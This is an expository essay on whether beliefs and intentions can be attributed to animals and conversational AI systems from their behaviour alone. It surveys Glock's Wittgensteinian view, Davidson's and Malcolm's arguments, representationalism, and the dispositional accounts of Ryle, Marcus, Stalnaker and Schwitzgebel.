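# Attributing thoughts to animals and AI systems from behaviour, without appeal to inner representations

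## What is being attributed, and what a mental representation is

To attribute a thought to a creature is to say that it believes, wants or intends something, usually to explain what it does. A well-known example comes from the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, runs on to the oak and barks up into its branches. People watching say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

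Malcolm thought the watchers were right, but Donald Davidson retold the story in *Rational Animals* (1982) to cast doubt on that. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* mentions similar cases: a cat that meows at the door because she wants to come in, and a monkey that fails a test because he does not remember the answer. Almost everyone understands such remarks, but it is hard to say what would make them true. Many philosophers think that the dog can have a thought about the cat only if something in its brain stands for the cat. Others think that what the dog does, and what it would do in other circumstances, can be enough, whatever its brain contains. The disagreement now extends to AI systems that converse in text.

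Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animal Minds: A Non-Representationalist Approach* (2013), uses "thought" broadly, to cover believing, desiring and intending. Most philosophers call these states "propositional attitudes", a label Glock considers misguided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) breaks a sentence such as "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life" into a subject (Ahmed), an attitude (hoping) and a proposition, which is what the words after "that" express. Someone else might fear or doubt the same proposition. Belief is the attitude at the centre of the debate, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true.

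Someone can think that something is true without silently saying it to themselves. In the Stanford entry's example, Harry rarely considers plaid ties, but he thinks they are hideous even while he is attending to other things. The dog might likewise think that the cat is up the oak without any inner speech.

### Three questions about the dog

We can ask three questions about the dog's thought: what having it consists in, how the people at the window can know that the dog has it, and exactly which thought it is. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), draws nearly the same distinctions and warns against confusing what it is to have a thought with the evidence that a creature has one. She compares this to Lyme disease. A rash is good evidence of the disease, though some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes, but the disease does not consist in the rash. The dog's barking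 may likewise be only evidence of its belief. On some accounts, though, barking up the oak is part of what it is for the dog to believe that the cat is there, much as singing in tune is part of what it is to be a good singer.

An attribution can also be false when the evidence for it is good. Davidson imagines an onlooker who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and sees one following an aeroplane. The onlooker may have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy the plane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. Davidson grants that the onlooker could be justified in saying this, but holds that it is false. The missile moves that way because the people who built it had the desire and the belief. This case is easy because a better explanation exists and other people know it. Davidson concedes that there is often no better explanation for what a dog does.

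The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) sets out two standard arguments for inferring a mind from behaviour. The first is an argument from analogy. Humans who have minds also have some further feature, such as success on a memory task or a neocortex (the outer part of the mammalian brain), so animals of a species that shares this feature probably have minds too. This argument is shaky even from one human to another, and weaker still from one species to another. The second is an inference to the best explanation, which concludes that an animal has a mind because this explains its behaviour better than any rival hypothesis. Its strength depends on which rivals the observer has considered.

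In both arguments, the thought is hidden and the observer infers it from signs. Some philosophers reject this view and think that a dog's pawing and barking can *express* its state of mind, so that the observer sees what the dog thinks, as one might see that a friend is angry.

### Content and opacity

The content of a thought is what the creature believes, wants or intends, and speakers usually give it in a that-clause, such as "that the cat went up the oak". A belief's content determines what would make it true. Suppose people watching a dog say it believes that the cat went up the oak, when the cat actually went up the maple. If they have described the belief correctly, it is true only if the cat went up the oak, so it is false.

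Stating the content of a thought exactly is harder than it looks. If the dog is pawing the oak, and the oak is the oldest tree in the garden, then the dog is pawing the oldest tree in the garden. But in a report of a thought, replacing one phrase with another for the same thing can make a true report false. Philosophers call this feature opacity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives the example of Sam, who believes that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals. Franklin was also the first postmaster general of the United States, but it may be false that Sam believes the first postmaster general invented bifocals, because Sam may not know that they were the same man.

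Unlike Sam, who can answer questions about postmasters, the dog cannot tell us whether it thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in the garden or up the tree the cat chose last time. This is one of Davidson's reasons for doubting that dogs have thoughts at all.

A speaker can say *of* a particular oak that the dog thinks the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog conceives of the tree. Philosophers call this a *de re* report (Latin for "about the thing"). It is less demanding than a *de dicto* report, which is also meant to capture how the thinker conceives of the object. According to the philosopher David Armstrong, people who say that Fido believes the cat is up the tree ordinarily mean it *de re*.

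Opacity alone is not enough to establish whether inner labels or a person's answers are more basic. Sam can believe that Franklin invented bifocals without believing that a postmaster general did, even though Franklin was one. This can seem to require two separate labels for Franklin in Sam's head, with the invention attached to only one of them, and that might be the right explanation. But the difference also appears in what Sam says and would say. He answers "Franklin" when asked who invented bifocals, but shrugs when asked whether a postmaster general did.

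### What the thought is about, and what might stand for it

The verb "represent" takes two kinds of subject. Someone who says that *the dog* represents the cat as being up the oak may mean only that the dog takes the cat to be up there, or may mean that something *in* the dog, perhaps a pattern of nerve activity, represents the cat. A representation in the second sense is a separate thing from what it represents. For example, a map that represents a river as lying north of a mountain is a sheet of paper with ink on it, which can tear or fade without affecting the river. In Malcolm's story, the thought is about a cat and a tree in the garden, while any item that represents them is inside the dog.

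A mental representation is an inner state or item that stands for something, can be right or wrong about it, and helps to cause what the creature does. Smoke goes with fire but doesn't represent it in this sense, because smoke is never mistaken about fire. Williams reports in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* (2017) that many philosophers also require the content of a genuine representation to make a difference to its effects. A heavy book can hold a door open, but its content plays no part in this, since the door would stay open whatever was written in it. If the contents of inner states likewise made no difference to their effects, calling those states representations would add nothing to an explanation of behaviour.

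The philosopher Fred Dretske offered one exact account of how an inner state could meet these conditions. For Dretske, an organism represents that something is so if it contains a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only when that thing is so, and the subsystem is in that state. The Stanford entry on belief illustrates this with marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north slopes downward, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down toward the sediment and away from surface water, where the oxygen is toxic to it. The magnets' function is to indicate the safe direction. A subsystem can fail to perform its function, so the account allows for error. If the bacterium were moved to the southern hemisphere, where magnetic north slopes upward, the same magnets would steer it toward the oxygen.

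Dretske did not conclude that bacteria have beliefs. They cannot learn by association, and they lack the integrated set of such subsystems that he thought belief requires. So a creature can have a representation inside it without having thoughts.

The reverse possibility matters more for Malcolm's dog. Suppose that programmers give a chess computer many specific strategies, and that as a result it nearly always tries to bring its queen out early. Nothing in the program has the content "get the queen out early", and that instruction can't be quickly derived from anything in it. Still, an opponent who says that the machine likes to get its queen out early is describing a real pattern in its play, and can use that pattern to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most philosophers would not credit any existing chess computer with a literal belief about its queen. The example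 proves nothing about what goes on in dogs, but it does show that a description of a system's goals can fit its behaviour without fitting any single item inside it.

Suppose people at a window watch a dog run to an oak and bark up it, and they say that the dog has a thought about the cat. This does not by itself imply that something in the dog stands for the cat. The parties disagree about whether having a thought is like having a bone, which is a separate object one could look for, or like having a limp, which is found only in how the dog walks. Inferring an inner stand-in for the cat requires a further premise, for instance that no dog could behave this way without one. Representationalists argue for premises of this kind, and they may be right, but the people at the window have not committed themselves either way.

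The dog's mistake does not supply the missing premise. The dog thinks the neighbour's cat is in the oak when it is in the other tree, but its thought is still about that cat, a real animal. So the thought need not be about an inner cat, even though there is no cat in the oak.

No one in this dispute denies that the dog needs a brain. *Minds, Brains, and Capacities* (Glock 2020) distinguishes an ability from its "vehicle", the physical structure that enables whoever has the ability to exercise it. The dog's ability to keep track of cats certainly has a vehicle, but it is a separate claim that the vehicle, or any part of it, stands for cats.

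### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings, that engineers train to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Training adjusts the settings step by step until the predictions fit an enormous body of writing. Developers then train the network further to hold conversations, follow instructions and use software tools. To use a tool, the model produces a command in an agreed format, another program carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as new input. A model has no face or posture, so its behaviour consists of the text it produces, the choices it makes among options, and its use of tools, such as searching a database or changing a file. The numbers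 that pass through the network as it runs correspond to activity in the dog's brain. They are where a researcher would look for inner representations, and they don't count as behaviour. Suppose a user tells such a system that the cat ran up the oak, and the system then sends a gardening robot to the oak with a ladder. A bystander might well say that the system thinks the cat is up there, and the same three questions arise about that remark.

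### The positions

There are five competing views of what such remarks amount to. Glock holds that thoughts are tied to abilities of the whole animal, which it shows in its behaviour, posture and expressions. Dispositionalists hold that to believe the cat is up the oak is to have tendencies that fit its being there, such as tendencies to bark at the oak and to show surprise when the cat walks out from behind the maple. Interpretivists hold that a creature has a belief if the best interpretation of its behaviour as a whole assigns it that belief. Roskies points out that this answers all three questions at once. Representationalists hold that to have a thought is to have a mental representation with the same content, playing the right role in the creature's mental life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. Sceptics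 doubt that there are mental representations, or that there are beliefs, and the most radical conclude that no sentence about what a dog or a person believes is literally true.

Whether thought requires language is a separate dispute from the one between these positions. Lingualists hold that only creatures with a public language, such as English or a sign language, can have thoughts. Davidson was both an interpretivist and a lingualist, while Glock rejects lingualism.

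Consciousness is a further question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats animal thought and animal consciousness as two sets of problems, and someone can ask whether the dog believes that the cat is up the oak without first settling whether there is anything it feels like to be that dog. Consciousness matters to the answer only on some accounts of belief. Many recent dispositionalists count a tendency to *feel* surprise, not just to show it, among the tendencies that make up a belief. The philosopher Declan Smithies goes further and argues that to believe something is to feel conviction about it, or to be disposed to. If he is right, a dog or a language model that felt nothing would have no beliefs, however it behaved.

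## Thoughts as abilities shown in what animals do

Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, agrees that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, but he doesn't think dogs can have every thought that people can. He places himself between the lingualists and those he calls mentalists, who hold that animals' thoughts differ from ours only in degree, because their senses give them different information. He thinks animals can have simple thoughts, and he finds the same view in common sense and in Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher he draws on most. In his opinion, Davidson's arguments from opacity, concepts and holism help to show how far thought requires language, but they don't rule out simple thoughts.

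This position rests on Wittgenstein's principle that a creature can have a thought only if it can display that thought in behaviour. Glock (2024) defends the principle in *Thought, Language and Animals*. He regards it as part of the concept of thinking rather than an empirical finding about animals, and he denies that the concept also requires a language or a specific event in the nervous system.

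People who study dogs have to find out whether real dogs have the ability. In *Wittgenstein and Beyond*, a volume of essays on Glock's work, Pfisterer, Rathgeb and Schmidt explain that Glock separates what a creature must be able to do to count as reasoning from whether a given species does it. He calls his method "impure conceptual analysis" because he thinks that work on one question affects the other. For instance, what biologists learn about crows might show that a philosopher's account of reasoning was wrong or useless.

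### The case against an inner sentence

Early in his career Wittgenstein believed in something like inner sentences. In 1919 he wrote to Bertrand Russell that a thought consists of psychical constituents, which have the same sort of relation to reality as words have. He later gave this up. One of his reasons appears in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path with a stick. The picture would look the same if the man were sliding downhill in that position. People take it to show a climb because of how they use such pictures. Adding an arrow that points uphill would not settle which is meant, because what the arrow means also depends on how people use it.

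Suppose scientists found a pattern in a dog's brain that matched a cat in an oak as closely as a picture could. The pattern might belong to a belief that the cat is there, a wish that it were, or a memory of when it was. To find out which, the scientists would have to look at what the dog does. Representationalists can accept this, because they already say that a representation must play the right role in the creature's mental life to be a belief. So Wittgenstein's argument counts against inner pictures that carry their meaning by themselves, which few people now believe in. But if the role mostly explains what makes a representation a belief, a critic can reasonably ask what the picture adds.

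In "The dog believes that the cat is up the oak", the words "that the cat is up the oak" specify what the dog thinks without naming a part of the dog. The grammar of belief reports also makes an inner item look necessary, because the sentence resembles "The dog chases the cat", and a dog can't chase a cat unless there is a cat to chase. By analogy, believing would need an object too, perhaps a sentence in the dog's head. Glock answers with a distinction he takes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, between what someone thinks and their thinking it. If you and I both think that water is potable, we think the same thing, and it is true or false whether or not anybody thinks it. But my thinking it and your thinking it are different facts, one about me and one about you.

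If the words we use to report a dog's thought named a part of the dog, two dogs barking up the same oak could not think the same thing, since neither has the other's parts. A representationalist will reply that each dog can have its own inner item with the same content, just as two people can own copies of the same newspaper. This reply answers the objection, but it only shows that such items are possible.

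Glock calls the term "propositional attitude" misguided because of the same worry about grammar. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein have often made this complaint. A dog that fears that its master will beat it is afraid of a beating, not a proposition. If fearing were an attitude to a proposition, we should be able to say that the dog fears the proposition that its master will beat it, which is absurd. The word "attitude" is also odd, since it normally means something like approval or hostility towards a thing one already has in mind.

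The label matters more for animals than for people, because it suggests that a dog must grasp an abstract object before it can believe anything. Davidson thought something close to this, and *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, Keil's comment on Glock's work, quotes his remark that "language is the organ of propositional perception". For Davidson, a creature can see sights and hear sounds without language, but perceiving *how things are* takes a grasp of propositions, which develops along with language. Many philosophers who use the label mean something weaker, and in that sense it does little harm. They think that a that-clause classifies a state of mind much as a number of kilograms classifies a stone's weight, which does not require the stone to grasp numbers.

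Glock also objects to the "encephalocentric" picture of the mind, which puts thinking in the brain. The dog runs to the oak, looks up and eventually loses interest, and its brain does none of these things. Wittgenstein wrote that we ascribe seeing, hearing and consciousness only to living human beings and to what behaves like them, and a brain doesn't behave like a human being. In remarks published as *Zettel* (1967), he also suggested that there might be no process in the brain correlated with thinking, so that nobody could read thoughts off brain processes. Glock rejects some of Wittgenstein's claims about the brain, and his own view doesn't depend on such a strong claim.

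But a representationalist can also say that the dog itself thinks. A footballer kicks the ball with her foot, and the dog might likewise think with a part of its brain that stands for cats. So even if we accept each of these points, they only remove some reasons for assuming an inner item and don't show that there isn't one. Glock's positive case rests on the other half of his view, that an animal's behaviour is enough to make sense of saying that it thinks something.

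### Cats, dogs and tomorrow

Wittgenstein's main example is a cat stalking a bird. In section 647 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he asks what the natural expression of an intention is and points to such a cat, or to an animal that wants to escape. The cat crouches, creeps forward, freezes when the bird looks up and creeps forward again. Wittgenstein connects this with what people say about sensations. A hurt child cries before it can say it is in pain, and adults later teach it to use words too. Intention likewise has an expression before there are words for it. How well observers read such expressions is a separate, empirical question.

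In section 650, Wittgenstein notes that we say a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid its master will beat it tomorrow, and he asks why not. Elsewhere in the book, he says that a dog believes its master is at the door, and asks whether it can also believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow.

It is hard to find anything a dog could do that would show that it fears a beating *tomorrow*. It can cower when its master picks up a stick. If it cowers all evening, that shows that it is afraid, but not that it fears a beating tomorrow rather than tonight or next week. A person could show this by saying "tomorrow", crossing off a day on a calendar, or arranging to be away that day. More generally, a creature can have only the thoughts that its behaviour could show. It doesn't have to show them, so a dog can believe that its master is at the door while it lies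 quietly on its bed.

This limit differs between species. In *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays* (2007), Raby, Alexis and colleagues kept jays in a cage with a compartment at each end. On alternate mornings they shut each bird in one compartment with breakfast or in the other without it. Later, in the evening, they unexpectedly gave the birds nuts, which the birds could hide in either compartment. The jays hid more nuts in the compartment where they had got no breakfast. They may simply have come to associate that compartment with hunger, but the experiment at least shows what behaviour directed at tomorrow morning might look like in an animal without words, and Wittgenstein's question about the dog does not rule out such behaviour.

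One objection is that the limit rests on confusing having a thought with giving evidence of it, which Roskies warns against. Perhaps the dog does fear tomorrow's beating but can't show it. A follower of Wittgenstein will ask how this dog differs from one without that fear and, if the answer is that their brains differ, what makes that difference a fear about *tomorrow*. A representationalist might answer that the brain state is about tomorrow because of how it affects other inner states, even if it never affects the dog's behaviour. The examples of the cat and the dog do not settle this disagreement.

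### Thinking something and having the thought

Malcolm, who had studied with Wittgenstein, told the story of the dog and the two trees in *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972), an address to the American Philosophical Association. The dog in the story thinks something, but Malcolm can still call animals thoughtless because he distinguishes thinking that something is so from having the thought that it is so.

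A woman walking to the corner to catch a bus thinks that the bus stops there, or she would be walking somewhere else, but the thought need not have occurred to her. If she then stops because it strikes her that the oven is still on, she has *had the thought* that it is on. Malcolm points out that we naturally say that a dog thinks it is about to be fed, but not that the thought has just occurred to it. In his view, having thoughts in this sense requires language, so animals can think that things are so without having thoughts.

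Malcolm used the distinction against Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher who denied that animals think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Malcolm, Descartes meant by "thought" the kind that a person entertains or is struck by. On Malcolm's reading, Descartes mistakenly treated such thoughts as part of everything mental, even feeling and seeing, so when he denied them to animals, he had to deny animals any mental life and regard them as machines. Someone who accepts the distinction can agree with Descartes that no proposition ever strikes a dog, and still say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak.

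Language may not be the right place to draw the line. The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee called Sultan spent over an hour failing to reach a banana outside his cage with sticks that were too short. Sultan gave up and began to play with two hollow sticks. When he happened to hold them end to end, he pushed the thinner one into the thicker one, jumped up, ran to the bars and began pulling in a banana. An observer would naturally say that something had occurred to him. If what matters is being able to display a thought, as Glock says, Sultan's sudden change of behaviour may display this kind of thought too, though a single case observed by a keeper is weak evidence.

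In Glock's broad use of the word, the dog's belief about the cat is a thought even if nothing ever strikes the dog.

### The charge of behaviourism

Readers new to this view often take it for behaviourism. Philosophical behaviourists claimed that a statement about someone's mind means the same as some statement about what they do or would do. A well-known problem with this claim is that animals and people can have thoughts without acting on them. Jane Goodall, who studied wild chimpanzees in Tanzania, described a young male called Figan who noticed a banana hanging above Goliath, an older and more powerful male. Figan glanced at the fruit and at Goliath, then went and sat where he could no longer see the banana. Fifteen minutes later Goliath left, and Figan went straight over and took the banana. While he sat there, he presumably thought that there was a banana in the tree, although he was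 doing nothing about it.

Glock's principle concerns the capacity to display a thought, and a creature can have a capacity without exercising it. A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. Figan was able to show what he thought about the banana, and did so once Goliath had gone. Even his waiting was part of the pattern, as keeping still is part of stalking.

Another difference from behaviourism is that, on this view, what the dog does about the cat depends on what else it thinks and wants. If it wants to chase the cat, it will run to the oak, but if the cat has scratched it before, it may slink away. So no fixed list of movements means the same as "the dog thinks the cat is up the oak", and Glock doesn't need one. Pfisterer and colleagues report that he favours "connective" over "reductive" analysis, meaning he tries to show how concepts depend on one another without translating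 one set into another. Describing a cat as *stalking* a bird already credits it with a purpose, whereas a strict behaviourist would want to describe only the movements of its legs.

Malcolm made a similar point with Wittgenstein's notion of a criterion. What a man says and does in certain circumstances is the criterion for his having a sore foot, but it is not the sore foot itself. A criterion is part of what "sore" means and gives us good grounds for saying that someone's foot is sore, but those grounds can still mislead us in a particular case, since the man might be acting.

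These replies answer the charge that Glock *identifies* thoughts with behaviour, but they are less successful against cases in which the capacity itself is missing. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", people who feel pain but have trained themselves to suppress every sign of it. Glock can say that they are able to show their pain and choose not to. Total paralysis is more difficult, because a paralysed woman may be fully awake and able to think about her children but unable to move even an eye. Defenders of Glock's view can say that she has kept the ability and lost only the means of exercising it, as a pianist does when someone locks the piano. That seems right for a person who used to talk and act.

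Behaviour can't show what the "Weather Watchers" think. The British philosopher Galen Strawson described these imaginary creatures in *Mental Reality* (1994). They are rooted to the ground, take a great interest in the weather and have hopes about it, but neither they nor any of their kind have ever been able to behave in any way. Strawson thinks they are possible, but anyone who accepts Glock's principle must say that they are not, or that it makes no sense to credit them with one thought about the weather rather than another. Readers who find the Weather Watchers easy to imagine will take them as a counterexample to the principle. Wittgenstein would have asked what entitles us to say that they hope for rain, when they do no more than a rock does.

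### How a thought can make a difference

The dog ran to the oak *because* it thought the cat was there. Representationalists have a simple account of this "because". They say that an inner item that stands for the cat being up the oak helps to cause the running. If there is no such item, it is not obvious how the thought could explain anything.

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm imagines a complete theory of the nervous system, with laws that link each state of an animal's nerves to the movement that follows, given how the animal is built. Such a theory would give sufficient conditions for every bodily movement that has no outside physical cause. He argues that it would leave no room for explanations by desires and intentions, because the movement would have happened whatever the animal wanted or intended. If he is right, discovering how the dog's nerves work would show that its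 thought about the cat had nothing to do with its running.

Glock doesn't have to accept this. A theory of the dog's nerves explains why particular muscles contracted when they did. The people at the window want to know why the dog went to the oak and not to the maple. The dog could have gone round the flower bed or jumped over it, moving its muscles differently, and still ended up at the oak. Its thought about the cat explains why it would have gone to the oak by either route. The two explanations answer different questions and can both be true.

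Davidson sharpened the problem in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but for some other reason. Suppose the dog's food bowl is at the foot of the oak. The dog wants the cat, which it thinks is up the tree, and it also wants its dinner. It runs to the oak. Davidson would say that either desire explains the run only if it caused the run. Glock can reply by asking what the dog would have done if the bowl had been in the kitchen. If it would still have run to the oak, its dinner was not the reason. We can test this on another occasion by moving the bowl.

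A critic will then ask what in the dog makes these facts hold, since something in its brain must account for its following the cat and ignoring the bowl. Glock agrees that abilities have physical vehicles, and he leaves the details to neuroscience. The philosopher Ruth Millikan is more interested in those details. In *What's Inside a Thinking Animal?*, Millikan (2014) compares the philosopher's work to very abstract theoretical psychology or neurology. She thinks philosophers can suggest which functions, and so which structures, are sensible to look for, but that the questions are ultimately empirical and armchair argument won't get far.

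Her position challenges Glock's view only on one point, which is that it doesn't explain how the dog does what it does. If researchers find structures in the dog that stand for cats and steer its running, representationalists will have a good explanation of the dog's ability. But it still won't follow that having the thought *consists* in having those structures.

Markus Wild, a Swiss philosopher who works on animal minds, thinks that Glock should take more from biology. According to Pfisterer and colleagues' summary of his chapter, Wild asks what an animal needs to have cognitive capacities and desires, and how researchers should find out what its mental states are about. He argues that Glock can answer neither question without adding what Wild calls the "teleosemantic capacity approach". Teleosemantics is the attempt to explain content by biological function, as in Dretske's account of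 the bacterium with its magnets. Wild combines it with Glock's talk of capacities, so that, roughly, what an animal's capacity is *for* helps to determine what its state is about. He also wants a "hydraulic ethology", which would study the causes of animal behaviour as well as interpret it. Without these additions, he argues, Glock's main argument for animal cognition fails.

The addition would help with the dog, whose barking fits both the thought that the cat is up the tree and the thought that something furry is. A biological function might give a reason to prefer one description over the other. The addition would also bring Glock closer to his opponents, since many of those who explain content by function apply the idea to inner states. Glock would have to apply it only to capacities of the whole animal.

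### How much like us an animal must be

Wittgenstein wrote that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. Keil finds this remark under-argued, but he agrees that human beings are the clearest cases of creatures with beliefs and intentions, and that it is an open question whether other animals are similar enough to count as such creatures too. Everything is like everything else in some way, so a useful comparison has to say in what respect. Keil compares abilities and finds many similarities and many differences. For example, dogs and people both have needs, sense organs and flexible behaviour, but only people have built telescopes or wondered about animal rights.

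He therefore sees little point in asking whether animal minds differ from ours in degree or in kind. Some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't, even though there is no sharp line between them. In the same way, evolution in gradual steps can still lead to an enormous difference between the two ends. Keil adds that Glock draws a line too. Glock's main test for rationality is whether an animal's behaviour is "plastic, responsive to altering circumstances", which some higher animals pass and creatures with rigid, inborn responses fail. So Glock also faces borderline cases, but lower down, somewhere between crows and fruit flies.

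Keil also complains about our vocabulary. We made words such as "believe" and "intend" for adult human beings, and when we apply them to infants, animals or robots, we add qualifiers like "at least rudimentary" or "in an attenuated sense". He thinks these qualifiers are easy to produce and explain little. Glock had conceded part of this in 2000. He wrote that ascribing even simple thoughts to animals is incongruous, because our rich idiom has conceptual connections that go beyond the behaviour to which we apply it. For example, when we say that a man thinks the cat is up the oak, we expect him to be able to say why he thinks so and to admit it if he was wrong, but we don't expect either from the dog.

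Glock and Keil disagree most sharply about reasons. Glock (2019), in *Agency, intelligence and reasons in animals*, argues that higher animals can act for reasons. In his view, when a person takes an umbrella because it is raining, her reason is the rain, not her belief that it is raining. If reasons are facts as the agent sees them, the dog can run to the oak for a reason without reflecting on its own mind. Keil replies that a fact becomes a reason only when someone adopts it as one, and that animals take no part in giving and asking for reasons. A sensible observer can judge the dog's behaviour in light of the facts, but this is very different from the dog deciding what counts in favour of running.

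Niederl (2021) reports in *Practical Animal Reasoning* that Glock also denies that animals can conceive of reasons *as* reasons. So Glock and Keil agree that dogs lack this ability, but disagree about whether acting for a reason requires it. Niederl argues that animals do meet Glock's own criteria for having the concept of a reason. But even if Keil is right, it doesn't follow that the dog has no belief about the cat.

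The philosopher Maria Alvarez raises a more direct doubt about whether animals have beliefs. According to Pfisterer and colleagues, she thinks we can explain the behaviour Glock relies on without granting animals any awareness *that* something is the case. A dog that chases a visible cat, for example, may need only to see the cat. Malcolm's dog is a harder case for her, because there is no cat in the oak for it to see. But an old habit of barking up trees after a chase might explain the barking, and one would want to know whether the dog would look elsewhere if it heard the cat in the maple.

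Helen Steward, another contributor to the volume, raises the opposite objection to Glock's account, that it may not exclude plants. Glock holds that plants only process information and do not behave at all. Steward argues that his distinction between processing information and behaving doesn't justify this, and that some plants might even count as agents on his account. Glock could reply by requiring more flexibility than plants have, but he would then need to say how much is enough.

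## Beliefs as patterns of dispositions

Glock ties an animal's thoughts to what it is *able* to do, whereas dispositionalists tie them to what it *tends* to do. A dog may be able to bite the postman without having any tendency to. A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something in certain circumstances. Salt, for example, is soluble even when dry, because it tends to dissolve when put in water. So dispositionalists can agree with Glock that a creature may have a belief without acting on it.

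The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic version of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater readily says so, disagrees with people who deny it and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters. Some of these dispositions require language, but a dog that stops at the edge of a frozen pond and backs away shows some of the others.

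### Three definitions

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a definition of belief meant to cover animals and small children in *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* (1990). On her definition, a creature believes that something is so if, given its desires, needs and circumstances, it is disposed to act as if that thing were so. She thought belief relates a creature to a state of affairs, such as a bone being under a tree. A state of affairs is made up of things, properties and relations, so a dog can be related to one without having a sentence for it.

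It's not obvious how such a belief could be true or false, since a disposition to dig is neither. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, suggests an answer on Marcus's behalf. The rings in a tree trunk indicate the tree's age, and what they indicate is true, though we wouldn't call the rings themselves true. In the same way, the dog's dispositions link it to a state of affairs, and we call its belief true if that state of affairs obtains. Richard agrees with Marcus that dispositions help to explain belief, but thinks it is a mistake simply to define belief by them.

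The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true (quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02*, 2018). So if a dog wants a bone and believes there is one under the apple tree, it will tend to dig there, because digging there would get it the bone if the belief were true.

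Marcus takes a creature's desires as given and asks what it believes. Stalnaker's definitions leave both open, so a single action doesn't settle either. The dog might be digging because it believes there is a rat under the tree and wants to kill it. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm had already used the interdependence of belief and desire to argue against behaviourists who hoped to define each belief by behaviour alone. Stalnaker doesn't try to define beliefs and desires one at a time.

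The blog post also describes the philosopher Graham Oddie's objection to Stalnaker's definition of desire. In Oddie's example, a demon puts a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. By Stalnaker's definition, the man desires that radios be on, but he may see nothing good about it and feel no wish for it. If he doesn't really want the radios on, a tendency to act is not enough for desire.

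In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes feelings in his definition of belief. To believe something is to match, closely enough and in the right respects, the "dispositional stereotype" for that belief, which is the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it. He compares this to the stereotype of a tiger as having stripes and four legs, which a white tiger with three legs fails to match fully while still being a tiger. On his view, personality traits work in much the same way, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting a pattern that includes tending to get angry over small things and to stay angry after a fight.

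Schwitzgebel divides the dispositions into three kinds. Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to say and do things, phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, and cognitive dispositions are tendencies to move to other states of mind, for example by drawing a conclusion. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief, so the account avoids a problem that Schiller raises in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, where he argues that someone can believe something without being disposed to judge that it is so. *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2013) extends the account from belief to attitudes in general, which would include wanting and fearing.

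### A bone in the garden

Suppose a woman buries a meaty bone under the apple tree while her dog Fido watches. She now believes there is a bone under the tree. If a visitor asks where the bone is, she will tell him. She will plant her tulips somewhere else, and if she needs the bone she will dig it up. She would feel surprised to find only soil there. She may picture the bone when she looks at the tree, and she is ready to conclude that foxes might come.

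These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. She might not tell a neighbour about the bone because his dog would steal it, which would be no reason to doubt her belief. Schwitzgebel calls such a failure "excused". But if she plants her tulips under the apple tree and can't think what her spade has hit, she has probably forgotten the bone. Schwitzgebel has no exact rule for telling the two kinds of failure apart. Roughly, an excused failure is confined to special circumstances, and she would go back to behaving like a believer once the neighbour left. An unexcused failure makes other failures likely too.

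Fido can't tell anyone about the bone, but he can still match much of a stereotype suited to dogs. Kristin Andrews and Ljiljana Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, mention dispositions to dig when he is hungry for the bone, to be surprised if digging doesn't bring it up, and to salivate at the prospect of eating it. One could add a tendency to chase other dogs away from the tree. If he doesn't dig because he is on a lead, his failure to dig is excused.

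Suppose that a month later Fido still trots to the apple tree when he is hungry, but digs only if he smells the bone. If someone has removed it, he wanders off without showing surprise. Does he still believe that there is a bone under the tree? On Schwitzgebel's account, he partly matches the stereotype for that belief, and there may be no better answer than a description of what he does and doesn't tend to do.

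People have in-between beliefs too. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes she is afraid and suspicious. She is confident in some situations that he smokes and in others that he doesn't, so we can't describe her as 60 per cent sure. Schwitzgebel thinks we could know everything about Geraldine and still not be able to say that she believes he smokes or that she doesn't. Whether to call an in-between state a belief can depend on the purpose. If a child knows that the Pilgrims landed in 1620 but is unsure who they were, her teacher might say that she believes they landed then when predicting her mark in a quiz on dates, but not when discussing her grasp of history.

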